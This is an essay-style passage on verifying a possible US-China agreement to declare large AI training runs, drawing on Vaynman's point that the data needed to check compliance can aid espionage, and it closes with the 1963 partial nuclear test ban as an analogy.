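Treaties could give governments the right to look for hidden projects abroad, but better monitoring doesn't always make treaties easier to reach. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* explains that the information each country needs to check the other's compliance can also help it win a war. To prove that a weapon is not at any of its bases, for example, a country has to reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets.

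The effect of a new technology depends on how it works. Better satellites make agreements easier, because they need no permission and countries would use them to spy on each other anyway. Inspection equipment helps if the inspected country can limit what the equipment records and verify that limit. Better methods of concealment do harm, because they force countries to demand more intrusive inspections, which reveal more secrets.

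Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this reasoning to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. One data centre might serve customers, companies' research and the armed forces, so inspectors checking its records could learn how quickly the inspected country can gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. AI makes the problem worse, because a rival could use it to work out a laboratory's research schedule from records that looked harmless, perhaps years after collecting them.

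He expects this to become a cycle. A country that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt and demand more access, which makes the first country fear spying even more. A more powerful monitoring tool can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

Daley proposes breaking part of the cycle with inspection systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and let that country check what they have collected. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a hostile state. It also wouldn't persuade a country to accept inspections if that country expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, because it would gain more from secrecy than from a warning about its rival.

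In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides never agreed on how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections. A similar compromise on AI would cover the largest data centres and leave out the small sites where a hidden project is most likely to be.
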